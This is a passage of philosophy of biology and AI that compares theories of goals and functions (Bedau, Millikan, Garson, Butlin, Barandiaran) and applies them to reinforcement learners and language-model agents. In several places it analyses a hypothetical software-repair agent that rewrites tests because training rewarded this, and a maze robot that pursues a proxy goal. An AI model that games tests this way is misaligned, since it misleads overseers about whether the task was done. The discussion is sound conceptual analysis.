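Because of the concession in his note, Bedau also has to deal with the difference between being good and appearing good. A heart benefits its owner whatever anyone thinks, whereas Peter's antibiotic benefits nobody and qualifies only because Peter thinks that it will. Bedau could require either an actual benefit or somebody's belief or intention that there will be one. Nothing is wrong with that condition in itself, but a mistaken belief that something is good is a representation, not a kind of value. Okasha considered representation the best candidate for something objective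 that goal-directed processes have in common.

Quilici Gonzales and colleagues also object that if survival and reproduction are the only natural goods, we could describe functions in those terms and drop the word "good". Woodfield had an example of something that helps a person without helping them to survive or reproduce: a mechanism that dulls pain during a fatal heart attack. The reviewers doubt that relieving pain would be its function, and it is hard to say without knowing why people have the mechanism. If it evolved because it helped people to survive lesser injuries, the painless death may be just a lucky side effect.

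### Harmful, accidental and useless outcomes

Other counterexamples involve behaviour that does harm. Nguyen discusses a man whose torture is so severe, and so certain to continue, that he would be better off dead. His heart surely still has the function of pumping blood. Nguyen uses a distinction from Bedau to answer that the pumping must do the man some good but need not be best for him overall. Being alive is still worth something, even when suffering outweighs it. The same answer works for a smoker who goes out to buy cigarettes, since the pleasure is a benefit even if the damage to the lungs is greater.

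It does not work for Woodfield's calf, which gets nothing from sucking the tail. Bedau might say that the calf is really after milk and has mistaken the tail for a teat, but this becomes implausible if someone guides the calf to a teat and it goes back to the tail. Or he might say that sucking is the kind of behaviour that normally does calves good. This reply is better, but it relies on a standard of what is normal for calves. That standard cannot come from a benefit to this calf, and most likely comes from a history of selection. Bedau could also deny that the tail is a goal at all, but the calf's persistence makes that hard to accept.

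Self-sacrifice raises the question of whose good matters. Animals of some species breed once and then die. Their adrenal glands produce very high levels of glucocorticoids, hormones that break down the body's proteins, presumably to sustain the effort of mating. The hormones eventually kill them. Nguyen says that reproduction is itself a good for the animal, but this is a stretch unless one already counts whatever an animal has evolved to do as good for it.

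Bedau has an easier reply, because his diagnosis allows anything with interests to be the beneficiary. A worker honeybee that stings a bear dies and leaves no offspring, but the reply works in this case because the rest of the colony is safer. It is less clear that the reply works for animals that die from mating, because the beneficiaries would have to be offspring who do not yet exist, and philosophers disagree about whether coming into existence benefits anyone.

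If a benefit to anyone is enough, though, accidental benefits become a problem. The Sun's regulation of its own temperature benefits countless living things, since plants on Earth would die without it. Quilici Gonzales and colleagues point out that the noise a heart makes helps doctors detect disease, which is good for patients, but making noise is not one of the heart's functions.

Bedau can appeal to his grades here. Plants survive because the Sun is stable, but their survival does not explain its stability. Nor does the usefulness of heart sounds to doctors explain why hearts make them. This is a good reply, but it relies mainly on explanation rather than benefit. A requirement that the behaviour exist because of its effects would exclude the Sun even if plants had no interests. It would also exclude the marble in the bowl and the pendulum. Perhaps, then, goal-directedness requires this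 kind of explanation, and benefits merely tend to accompany it.

The hardest case for Bedau is a machine that pursues something of no use to anyone. An example would be a solar-powered robot that piles stones into columns in an abandoned quarry. It rebuilds a column when a storm knocks it down and finds another path when a rockfall blocks its way. If its builders had wanted columns, Bedau's note would cover the case, because they would have intended the columns to be of value. The difficulty arises if they wanted the quarry cleared and an error in the robot's program led it to build columns instead. An AI agent that rewrites tests when its designers wanted it to repair programs presents a similar problem.

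Bedau can reply that the robot merely behaves as if it had a goal, which is what he already says about equilibrium systems. This reply is consistent but not very convincing, because the robot seems much more like the woodpecker than like the marble. Someone who wanted to stop the columns from going up would do well to ask what the robot is trying to do and how it might get round an obstacle. The contrast between the woodpecker and the pendulum was supposed to be clear without a theory, but a person would probably have to accept Bedau's theory first to be sure that the robot has no goal. The remaining option is to say that the columns are somehow good for the robot.

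### Can an artefact have interests?

Ordinary artefacts do not seem to have a good of their own. Dropping a watch is bad for its owner, but it is hard to see how it could be bad for the watch. That may not be because somebody made the watch, though.

Nguyen approaches the question by considering attempts to create living cells from non-living molecules. The biologist Steen Rasmussen's team regards a chemical system as alive if it combines a program that stores information and controls growth and reproduction, a metabolism that takes in resources, and a container that holds everything together. By 2016 the team had built systems with many of these features, but had not yet got DNA to copy itself effectively. Nguyen asks us to imagine the first complete system of this kind, which he calls Eve. Some part of Eve carries out its metabolism, and Eve would die without that part.

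Nguyen uses another example to argue that the function of Eve's metabolic part doesn't depend on her makers' intentions. Alice, a biologist who has made hundreds of cells like Eve, suffers a blow to the head and confuses the part that carries out metabolism with the part that stores information. She still remembers how to assemble a cell, and she builds Steve, an exact physical duplicate of Eve. Alice intends Steve's metabolic part to store information, but it keeps Steve alive by providing energy. Nguyen concludes that this is its biological function, that neither natural selection nor Alice's intentions gave it that function, and that the same must be true of its counterpart in Eve.

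Philosophers who think that functions require a history will reject the claim about Steve. But if a natural bacterium has interests, it would be odd to deny them to an exact copy just because the copy was made in a laboratory. So something can have a maker and still have a good of its own. This does not show that the quarry robot has one, since Nguyen's reason for attributing interests to Steve and denying them to a rock is that Steve is alive and the rock is not.

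If being alive matters because the parts of living things work toward ends, the same seems true of the parts of many machines. Nguyen quotes the philosophers John Basl and Ronald Sandler, who hold that a history of selection is enough for this kind of organisation and note that designers select the parts of artefacts for what they contribute. If being organised toward ends also gives a thing interests, then a thermostat has interests, and corrosion would be bad for it even if nobody lived in the house any more.

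Some people may accept that conclusion, but it would not save the value diagnosis. It explains a thing's interests by the ends it is organised toward, while Bedau wanted to explain goals by interests. He could avoid this by restricting interests to living things, but then he would have to say that the quarry robot has no goal, however resourcefully it rebuilds its columns. To do better, he would need to explain why a plant has interests and a vortex does not, without assuming that the plant has goals. Otherwise it may be simpler to keep the requirement that a behaviour exist because of its effects, and drop the one that those effects be good for someone.

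## Can a history of selection or learning give a system its goals?

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so pumping is the function. Wright's formula does not mention benefits, but it is too broad. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) repeats Christopher Boorse's counterexample of a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The formula wrongly implies that the leak's function is to poison people.

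### Selected functions

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander narrowed the theory by requiring a history of selection. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) gives a rough definition, on which a thing has the function F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and exists partly because they did. A trait's selected function is therefore an effect for which natural selection, or a similar process, kept the trait. Justin Garson's example is zebra stripes, which deter biting flies. Striped zebras left more offspring because flies avoided them, which is part of why zebras have stripes today. A trait's effects can thus help explain why it exists without any influence from the future, because the relevant effects are those of earlier copies of the trait.

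The theory also explains how something can have a function it cannot perform. As Garson says, a trait's function depends on its history, not on what its present condition allows it to do. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function because pumping is why hearts exist. This gives a standard of success that does not depend on benefit. Pumping would still be the heart's function even if its owner would somehow be better off without a pulse.

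A common objection is that "function" cannot mean "selected effect", because William Harvey discovered what the heart is for in the seventeenth century, long before anyone had heard of natural selection. Millikan replies that her definition is meant to identify what functions are, not to report what people mean by the word, just as chemists found that water was H₂O when people could already recognise it. Neander tried to answer the objection while keeping to conceptual analysis.

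None of this yet gives an animal a goal. Hearts have functions but don't pursue anything, and even when a whole animal's behaviour has a selected function, that function may not be what the animal pursues. Selection supplies a standard by which the plankton's movement can fail, but that standard concerns predators or oxygen, whereas the plankton pursue light.

### Crystals and synthetic cells

Natural selection does not require life. A clay crystal grows in layers, and each layer tends to repeat the irregularities of the one beneath. If some irregularities make crystals more likely to split, and the pieces seed new crystals, those irregularities will become more common. Bedau's *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?* (1991) used a population of evolving crystals in a lifeless world as a counterexample to the selection theory. As Nguyen reports the case, nothing in that world happens for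 the sake of anything else. Garson agrees that a crystal that doesn't split has not malfunctioned.

Defenders of selected functions have several replies. One, which Nguyen suggests on their behalf, is to restrict functions to parts of living things. This excludes the crystals but does not explain why life should matter if selection is what gives things their functions. It would also rule out selected functions in machines.

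Garson replies by narrowing what counts as selection, an approach he developed for a related case in which hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones. He first argued that selection requires a population whose members affect one another's chances, and that the rocks don't do this. Neander pointed out that waves grind rocks together, so hard ones wear down soft ones. Others suggested putting the rocks in a tumbler, where every rock affects every other. Garson now requires members of a population to help or hinder one another by using a common resource, as animals do at a waterhole.

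This requirement excludes the rocks, which aren't competing for anything. It is less clear that it excludes the crystals, because crystals that grow in the same water use up the same dissolved minerals, so each leaves less for the others. The requirement may also exclude genuine cases of selection. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, reports an example that Bourrat (2021) used against Garson, in which two plants at the edge of a desert face a drought. The hardier plant survives and the other dies, even if they are too far apart to affect each other.

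Babcock prefers to accept that non-living things have functions, though to a low degree. He points out that waves not only leave the hardest rocks behind but also sort rocks by density. Denser rocks collect lower down the beach, where they grind against each other, and lighter ones collect higher up, so different traits help rocks to last in different places. His view treats functions much as a graded theory treats the marble's goal. But the selection theory was attractive because it explained malfunction, and it is hard to believe that anything has gone wrong when a rock wears away.

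Perhaps a theory of goals can avoid the problem by combining selection with the systems approach. Behaviour would be goal-directed if it were persistent and plastic with respect to some outcome, and if it existed because earlier behaviour of the same kind had produced that outcome. The splitting crystals don't meet the first condition, and the marble in the bowl doesn't meet the second. A critic following Bedau would then imagine a crystal that meets both conditions because it rolls upright whenever a current tips it over, and its ancestors multiplied because they did the same. I suspect people would be less sure that this crystal lacks a goal than that the marble does, so the combination is an improvement, though it doesn't settle the matter.

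Nguyen uses synthetic life to argue that, contrary to the theory, functions do not need selection at all. His main counterexample was Eve, the first cell built from non-living molecules. If designing a cell counts as selection, he can still appeal to her duplicate, Steve, whose confused maker did not select the cell's metabolic part for metabolism. Nguyen assumes that whether a part has a biological function depends only on the organism's physical make-up, so exact duplicates must have the same functions.

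Millikan denies that a thing's organisation is enough to give it functions. She imagines scattered molecules accidentally forming an exact double of you. The double's heart pumps, but Millikan holds that pumping is not its function, because the heart isn't a copy of anything and no earlier heart explains why it exists. She compares the double to fool's gold. In the actual world, anything so well organised has a history of the right kind, so its organisation is a reliable sign that it has functions. But the organisation doesn't give it those functions, just as turning litmus paper red doesn't make something an acid.

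Steve may be a weaker counterexample than the accidental double, because he has a history. His maker follows a recipe that she learned by building hundreds of cells, and presumably she kept to it because those cells lived. They lived because a part of the same design carried out metabolism. Steve's part is therefore a copy of parts that did this, and exists partly because they did, whatever his maker now believes about it. The double has no such history, yet if its heart stopped, a surgeon would see the same emergency as in anyone else, and it would be strange to say that nothing had malfunctioned. Any standard that applies to the double must come from something other than its past, perhaps from what it needs to stay alive.

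### From selection to learning

Garson extends the idea of selected functions to learning. An infant tries different cries, finds that a piercing one brings its father, and starts using it more often. The piercing cry has outlasted the others because of its effect, so attracting the father becomes the cry's function. Unlike earlier versions of the theory, Garson's does not require anything to reproduce or copy itself.

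Learning also explains why a particular individual behaves as it does, which natural selection may not. Selection explains why stripes are common among zebras, but Garson doubts that it explains why a particular zebra has them. That zebra's stripes depend on the genes it inherited and how it developed. Learning, by contrast, changes the individual, and the effects of an infant's earlier cries explain why that infant now cries as it does. If goals are supposed to explain what an individual does, learning looks like a more promising source of them than selection.

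The philosopher Fred Dretske made learning essential to action. As Butlin sets out his theory, a system's output is an action if it meets three conditions:

- Internal states of some type are correlated with a feature of the environment.
- The system learns to produce that kind of output when it is in those states.
- It learns this partly because the states are correlated with that feature.

Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system already enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and learning connects that state to pecking. The connection forms because the state occurs when red pellets are in view. Dretske would therefore say that the state has come to represent red pellets, and that the bird pecks because it "thinks" they are in front of it.

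Daniel Dennett asked why evolution or design could not establish the same connection. One answer is that thermostats would then be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, presumably because some internal state tracks the season. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying on its own, and adds that an agent should have some independence from the information that went into making it. He accepts Dretske's learning requirement for the sake of argument. Dretske thought it ruled out artificial intelligence because he assumed that an artificial system could not be a product of learning, an assumption that machine learning makes hard to defend.

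### Why an image classifier has no goal

Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too broad. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned from labelled examples to sort images into 1,000 categories. After training, some pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the network to answer "panda". Training kept this connection because the pattern correlated with pandas. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. It has the function of classifying images, just as a heart has the function of pumping.

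What AlexNet lacks, in Butlin's view, is any sensitivity to what its outputs lead to. Its answer to one image has no effect on which image comes next, and the training procedure would ignore such an effect if there were one. In reinforcement learning, the system's action helps to determine the situation it faces next, and an action that earns nothing now may open the way to a large reward later. Butlin proposes that a system is an agent, and has goals, if and only if:

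- it produces some of its outputs selectively, in response to its inputs, through a process that includes learning; and
- that process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and has the function of increasing some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode of interaction.

Temporal-difference learning, a common method of reinforcement learning, shows how a later effect can shape an earlier action. The system keeps an estimate Q of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After acting, it updates the estimate by the rule

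Q ← Q + α(R + γQ′ − Q)

where R is the reward it has just received, Q′ is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, γ discounts later rewards, and α, the learning rate, sets how far each update goes. The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one.

Suppose a robot can take a coin worth 1, which ends the round, or pick up a key. The key earns nothing, but the robot can then open a chest worth 10. All estimates start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. In the first round that the robot tries the key, the estimate for the key stays at 0, because there is no reward yet and the estimate for opening the chest is also 0. Opening the chest then raises its own estimate to 0.5 × 10 = 5. The next time the robot picks up the key, the rule gives

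0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25

The estimate for the coin can never rise above 1, so the key now has the higher estimate. With further rounds, the key's estimate rises to 4.5 and eventually approaches 9, the value of the chest discounted by one step. The robot has to try the key at least twice before it has any reason to prefer it, which is why such systems usually take some actions at random.

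After training, the robot picks up the key because doing so led to the chest. Supervised learning could have produced the same choice, but only if somebody already knew that the key was the right answer. Butlin thinks this history also gives the robot a standard. Picking up the key succeeds or fails depending on whether it contributes to reward over the round, and this standard applies to the robot as a whole, since the whole robot acts and then faces the consequences.

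The method need not represent the consequences of actions. In Monte Carlo control, for example, the system plays many rounds, records the total reward that followed each action, and comes to favour actions with high averages. It stores nothing about which situation an action leads to, but Butlin still counts it as an agent because those situations affect the totals. He does not count a program that plans with a model of the world supplied by its programmer, because it has learned nothing. He also generally excludes a system that only has to find out which of several slot machines pays best, because its choices do not change the situation it faces.

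The requirement of learning looks arbitrary when applied to animals. A solitary wasp stocks its burrow with prey for larvae it will never see, so the benefit comes only later. Rather like Monte Carlo control, natural selection has in effect scored whole lives and kept the behaviour that did well. If sensitivity to later effects is what matters, the wasp's instinct seems to qualify. Butlin could reply that selection acted on a population of wasps and not on this wasp, and Garson's point about the individual zebra would support him. But then the woodpecker's hunting, as far as it is instinctive, would have a function and not a goal. Butlin acknowledges that his proposal still needs testing on biological cases.

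### The two histories of a language model

A language model in its first stage of training resembles AlexNet, because its guess about the next fragment of a text does not change what comes next. Butlin concludes that a model with only this training has no goals. The training never favoured a word for what it would let the model write later, even though the model appears to plan ahead when people use it to write whole paragraphs by feeding each output back in as input.

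Next-word training does give the model a standard, though it may not be the one its users have in mind. An output succeeds if it matches how the text continues, so a false sentence need not be a malfunction. For example, if a forum post recommends antibiotics for flu, a model that predicts "antibiotics" at that point has done what training selected it to do, even though the advice is wrong.

Writing in 2022 about models such as GPT-3, Butlin mentions that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, rewarding responses that people judged to be good. He does not say whether this made it an agent, but by his criteria it probably did, to some extent. The reward depends on the whole response, and each word becomes part of the input for the next, so training can favour an opening sentence because it leads to a better response. The case is clearer for the language model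 agents that developers now train on long tasks. An agent that repairs software may receive a reward only after dozens of steps. If it learns to run the faulty program before editing it, it does so because running it first led to more reward later, just as the key led to the chest.

Such an agent has two histories, which can set conflicting standards. Training on text prediction favours the most likely continuation of a document, which may be a common mistake, whereas reinforcement learning may have favoured the correct answer. Garson accepts similar conflicts in animals. The brain's reward system evolved to pursue things like food and sex, but in an addict, learning may have given it the function of pursuing cocaine instead. He considers this an interesting consequence of his theory, not an objection to it. When standards conflict in this way, the claim that an agent failed is incomplete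 unless we specify which process set the standard.

If the agent that rewrites tests was rewarded for doing so during training, then training selected that behaviour. The theory therefore implies fairly clearly that the agent isn't malfunctioning when it rewrites tests, even if its designers wanted something else. This is an advantage over theories that take the standard for malfunction from the designers, since it allows for a goal that nobody intended.

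As with the plankton, the verdict is less clear when the agent has learned to follow something that merely accompanied reward. Suppose a robot was rewarded for leaving a maze, and the exit was always next to a green door. In a new maze, where the exit and the green door are far apart, the robot goes to the door. Because the exit produced the reward, the history of training suggests that the robot's goal is the exit and that it has failed. But someone trying to predict or block its movements would do better to assume that its goal is the door.

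### Identical weights, different histories

If goals depend on history, two neural networks could have the same weights, the values that training adjusts, and still have different goals. Suppose reinforcement learning trains two delivery robots, each in its own building, to turn left at every junction. Turning left takes the first robot to a battery charger and the second to a mail room, and each is rewarded on arrival. By coincidence, they end up with the same weights. Someone then puts both in a third building, where turning left leads to a broom cupboard. On the historical view, the first robot has failed to reach a charger and the second has failed to reach a mail room, even though they are internally identical and would behave the same way in any building.

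Millikan would accept the corresponding result for functions, since she accepts it for the accidental double. It is harder to accept for goals, because we normally expect systems with different goals to differ in some other way, at least in what they would do if circumstances changed. But an engineer who understood every weight in both robots could not tell which had which goal without looking up how they were trained.

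Butlin discusses a more realistic case than such coincidences. Engineers can record what a reinforcement learner does in each situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same, much as developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The second network may behave almost exactly like the first, but Butlin denies that it is an agent. The later effects of the first network's actions explain why the training data look as they do, but the process that formed the second network took no account of those effects. Ordinary copying does not raise this problem, because a copied file has the same history as the original and so would share its functions.

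Even historical theories may differ on whether the mimic has a goal. Its habits seem to be copies of habits that earned reward, and they exist because engineers saw that those habits worked. On Millikan's rough definition, that seems enough to give them the same functions as the originals. Whether the mimic has a goal then depends on whether a system can inherit one by copying or has to learn from the consequences itself, and it is unclear what would decide this.

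Butlin considers the alternative of basing agency on what happens in the system when it acts, such as reasoning about which action to take. He objects that this would not separate AlexNet from DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. The difference is that DQN's outputs depend on estimates of the score to come, which training shaped by what happened next. Butlin therefore holds that a network whose weights engineers have frozen after training is still an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of process. (Whether to count the training process as part of the agent is a separate question.)

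### Functions from deployment

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues against using an AI system's history to explain why a pattern inside a network represents one thing rather than another. Etiological functions are those that derive from a system's history. The abstract appeals instead to "deployment functions". A system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the deployment function of answering them, even if its training only rewarded the prediction of text.

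It is harder to assign functions to the parts of a network, because engineers usually don't know what each part does and so can't have intended it to do that. The abstract gives the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals contribute to that by forming plates. Similarly, a part of a network has a deployment function if it contributes to what people use the whole system for. It can then malfunction, or misrepresent something, by failing to make its usual contribution.

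Historical functions also allow for malfunction and misrepresentation. The argument for preferring deployment functions is that researchers who study the insides of AI models mostly want to know how a model performs its present tasks and where it might go wrong, and what training once favoured may be irrelevant to that. This argument is persuasive for a chatbot whose present use has little to do with its training. Defining functions by deployment would also give our two delivery robots the same function, provided people now used them for the same job.

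But the proposal works less well for goals that nobody wanted. Suppose people use an agent to repair programs, and one part of the agent detects when the agent can edit the tests, which it then rewrites. This part does not help repair programs, so it has no deployment function, although it may be what a safety researcher is looking for. Under a historical theory, the part can have the function of helping the agent get reward, because training kept it for that reason.

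## Can a system set its own norms by keeping itself in existence?

The organisational account holds that a system's norms come from the conditions it must maintain to go on existing. On this view, the standard for the heart of Millikan's accidental double comes from what keeps the double alive, not from ancestors, training or a designer.

The account also offers a new answer to the equilibrium problem. A marble can stay at the bottom of a bowl indefinitely without doing anything, but a bacterium in equilibrium with its surroundings is dead, because a living one has to keep taking in energy and rebuilding parts that break down. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, argues that in such self-maintaining systems, goals replace equilibria and norms replace laws.

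### The bacterium as a minimal agent

Barandiaran and colleagues use the idea to define minimal agency, the simplest form of agency. They think most existing definitions describe an agent as doing something by itself, in an environment, according to some goal or norm. From this description they draw three conditions, each necessary and together sufficient. A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient is a clear example of minimal agency.

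The condition of individuality requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another observer, and so on. A bacterium avoids this regress because its chemical reactions build the membrane that encloses them, and the membrane keeps the reactions going. More generally, Barandiaran and colleagues look for a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. Sugar in the water lies outside the network because it does not depend on the bacterium, even though the bacterium depends on it.

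The system must also be the source of its interactions, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. This is hard to define. An agent need not supply the energy for its actions, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. Nor does it need to have more influence than its surroundings, since gravity dominates a dive from a cliff as much as an accidental fall. What distinguishes the diver is the jump, which changes how the diver and the surroundings go on to affect each other. In simplified form,

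dS/dt = F(S, E, p)

dE/dt = G(S, E, p)

Δp = H(S)

where S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and p stands for conditions that affect how they interact. The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike, but in the third only the system changes p. A bacterium does this by changing how often the filaments that propel it reverse their rotation, so that it keeps going for longer when the sugar is getting more concentrated. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose what to treat as a condition and what to treat as part of the system's state, and some researchers argue that all three conditions depend on choices of this kind.

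The remaining condition is normativity. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their own tremors, but the tremors are not actions because they do not follow any norm. When a cat warms her kitten, the warmth meets a norm of the kitten's, whose body has to stay within a certain temperature range, but the cat is the one who acts. The bacterium moves itself, and its movement can go well or badly, because sugar sustains the reactions it consists of and some other chemicals destroy them. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that there is something it ought to do, "not for an external observer but for itself".

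Barandiaran and colleagues have in mind a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. Real bacteria do not always work this way. Some also swim toward chemicals they cannot digest, because these happen to fit the receptors for a nutrient. Barandiaran and colleagues do not settle how to treat mechanisms, such as reflexes, that help an organism but work independently of the rest of it.

### Functions without ancestors

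Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, apply the same idea to the parts of a system. They keep Wright's thought that what a thing does helps to explain why it is there, but their explanation does not go back to earlier generations. Your heart keeps your blood moving, the blood keeps your body alive, and your body maintains your heart. On their account, a part has a function if it meets three conditions:

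- It contributes to maintaining the system's organisation.
- That organisation produces and maintains the part.
- The system produces several different structures, which contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

Oxygen meets the first condition but not the second, so it is useful to you without having a function. A part malfunctions when it no longer makes its contribution but the body still maintains it.

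Mossio and colleagues derive norms from the same circular dependence. A system with this dependence must behave in certain ways or cease to exist, so the conditions of its existence provide a standard for its activity. This account gives plausible results in cases that are difficult for theories based on selection. The double's heart has the function of pumping as soon as the double's body begins to sustain it, and the metabolic part of Nguyen's synthetic cell has its function regardless of what the cell's maker intended.

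Other implications of the account are less welcome. Heart sounds help doctors keep patients alive, which keeps the patients' hearts going, so Mossio and colleagues allow that making a noise may be a secondary function of the heart. They also allow that holding up glasses may be a secondary function of the nose. Identifying a malfunction also requires a comparison. Someone who has lost their sight and found other ways to get around no longer depends on their eyes to stay alive, so we can call the eyes defective only by comparing this person with people whose way of staying alive includes seeing. Mossio and colleagues accept that such classifications depend on context.

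### How a clot can be a mistake

Survival provides a standard for blood clotting, but platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, cannot detect threats to survival. Hill and colleagues explain that platelets have no receptor for injury. They respond instead to what Hill and colleagues call a marker, a short, repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that an injury normally exposes. If platelets meet the same sequence on a fatty deposit in an artery wall, they may start a clot although there is no injury. The mechanism has worked as usual, so the mistake lies in the mismatch between the marker and what the situation required.

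Hill and colleagues use the same distinction to answer an objection about autoimmune disease. If an immune system keeps attacking the body's own cells, a theory based on its behaviour might imply that destroying those cells is its goal. They reply that its goal is still to destroy infections, but it attacks the wrong cells because it cannot tell their markers apart from those of an infection. Learning can correct some mistakes of this kind. The worm *C. elegans* may approach harmful bacteria that smell like food, and later learn to avoid the smell, which is the marker in this case.

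Hill and colleagues, like Bedau, treat goal-directedness as normative, but they appeal to whether an action is accurate, timely and effective in its environment rather than to a benefit. They offer no theory of interests. Bedau could ask why the goal of clotting is to stop bleeding and not just to form clots wherever collagen is exposed. The natural answer is that stopping the bleeding keeps the animal alive, which sounds like a benefit. Hill and colleagues assume that organisms have survival goals, and say they know of no argument to the contrary. Their account therefore explains more about how goal-directed behaviour goes wrong than about what makes survival the standard, which the organisational account tries to explain.

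### From "needed for survival" to "ought"

A candle flame also maintains itself. Its heat vaporises wax, draws in fresh air and keeps the temperature high enough for burning to continue. A hurricane and the vortex in a draining bathtub, which Bedau contrasted with a plant, sustain themselves in roughly similar ways. Yet it would be odd to say that the flame ought to vaporise wax.

Mossio and colleagues derive norms from circular organisation, and they accept that flames and hurricanes have it. They deny only that the parts of a flame have functions, on the grounds that all its chemical ingredients combine to produce a single pattern. This is doubtful, because the flame makes a pool of melted wax, which feeds it, and an updraught, which brings it oxygen, and these look like different structures that contribute in different ways. Even if the parts had no functions, the flame would still have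 a norm on this account, because it has circular organisation.

Barandiaran and colleagues have a better reply, because they require a system to adjust its interactions in ways that help maintain it. Neither a flame nor a hurricane does this. A flame does not shelter from a draught, and a hurricane weakening over land does not turn back toward warm water. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, also reject persistence as a sufficient test of agency, since a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell would all pass it. They require a system to regenerate whatever channels its activity, as a cell regenerates its enzymes before the old ones wear out.

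These conditions exclude the flame from agency, but they do not explain why continuing to exist should count as success. A flame must vaporise wax to stay lit and must run short of wax or air to go out, but neither fact implies that the flame ought to do anything. Holt (2020) argues in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems* that the philosopher Peter McLaughlin's version of the organisational account relies on a value judgement that persistence is the only good for a biological system.

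A defender can reply that survival and destruction are not equivalent. A self-maintaining system exists now because its earlier activity met the conditions for its survival, and nothing about it exists because it led to the system's destruction. An onlooker who treats survival as the standard is therefore not choosing arbitrarily. This reply has some force, but it also applies to the flame. Regulation may supply what the reply lacks. A bacterium changes course when conditions get worse, so the difference between better and worse conditions affects what it does, whereas in a flame that difference affects only how long the flame lasts.

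If this is right, it could help Bedau explain why plants have interests and vortices do not. A plant regulates its activity in ways that keep it alive, whereas a vortex keeps going as long as there is water. But this kind of regulation consists largely of persistence and plasticity. The organisational account would then be a version of the systems approach that counts only outcomes on which the system's own existence depends.

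### Behaviour that does not serve survival

That restriction seems too severe, since plenty of goal-directed behaviour does not help the agent survive. Mossio and colleagues concede that reproductive organs have no function for the individual, because reproducing does not keep the individual alive. They suggest that organisms belong to a larger system that lasts across generations, and that reproductive organs help maintain that system. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) developed this reply further in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*.

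Programmed cell death raises a similar problem. Cells contain machinery for dismantling themselves, which a body uses to remove cells it does not need. Holt argues that the organisational account cannot give this machinery a function, because it destroys the cell that made it, and proposes letting a part function either for the system it belongs to or for other systems of the same type. This is a reasonable repair, but it weakens the original argument. A cell does not need to kill itself to go on existing, so the "ought" can no longer come from the cell's own need.

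Some goals have little to do with survival. A young male zebra finch learns his father's song by practising it thousands of times. Hill and colleagues describe recordings from the brains of such birds, in which neurons that release dopamine became more active when an attempt came closer to the father's song. They infer that the bird measures his attempts against an internal standard. Singing may later help him find a mate, but an attempt can fall short when no mate is present, and mistakes don't threaten his survival. The immediate standard seems to be the remembered song, which is a representation.

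Barandiaran and colleagues answer such cases by arguing that habits, like metabolism, can maintain themselves. A habit fades unless an animal keeps exercising it, so a network of habits can have its own conditions of survival. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes people in these terms. Someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher struggles to get a paragraph right, and by doing so she remains the kind of person who does that. The proposal also deals sensibly with Woodfield's calf, since sucking the cow's tail meets the standard set by the calf's habit but not the one set by its body.

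A nervous tic now poses the same difficulty as the flame. It may grow stronger every time it occurs, but it does not seem to have a goal. Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that they mean a network of habits that support one another, not one movement that reinforces itself. But it is unclear how much mutual support a goal would require.

### Why language models fail the test

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to language models. A model fails the condition of individuality because it does not produce or maintain itself. It is also unclear which system to assess, since the candidates include the text being processed, the network that transforms it, and the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. The model fails the condition of normativity because people chose the error measure used to train it, and because answering badly does not threaten its existence.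 It partly satisfies the condition of asymmetry. A prompt starts its activity, but each output becomes part of its next input, and memory, planning and tools give it more control over what happens next.

Engineers usually call a system more autonomous when it can work for longer without supervision. On this analysis, working longer unsupervised helps only with asymmetry. Barandiaran and Almendros also remark that language models do not notice their mistakes unless prompted to look. That is no longer good evidence, because an agent that repairs software can find and correct its own mistakes by running the program. But correcting a mistake does not show that the agent set the standard it failed to meet. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly exclude systems that optimise a function fixed from outside, which rules out most reinforcement learners, including those Butlin counts as agents. Popa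 relies on the same definition of minimal agency when she argues that an AI system's goals belong to people.

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, try to meet the three conditions without self-maintenance. The lower level of their system contains physical quantities, such as the weights x and y of two neural networks, X and Y. The upper level contains equations about what the networks compute, such as

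XY = YX

which requires the networks to give the same result whichever goes first. For an input d, the lower level adjusts x and y to reduce the error

(XY − YX)(d)

A separate rule at the upper level can replace this equation with another, which gives the system a new target without directly changing the weights. Ohmura and colleagues argue that the system itself therefore initiates its actions. They concede that how the system would arrive at "meaningful" goals is not yet clear.

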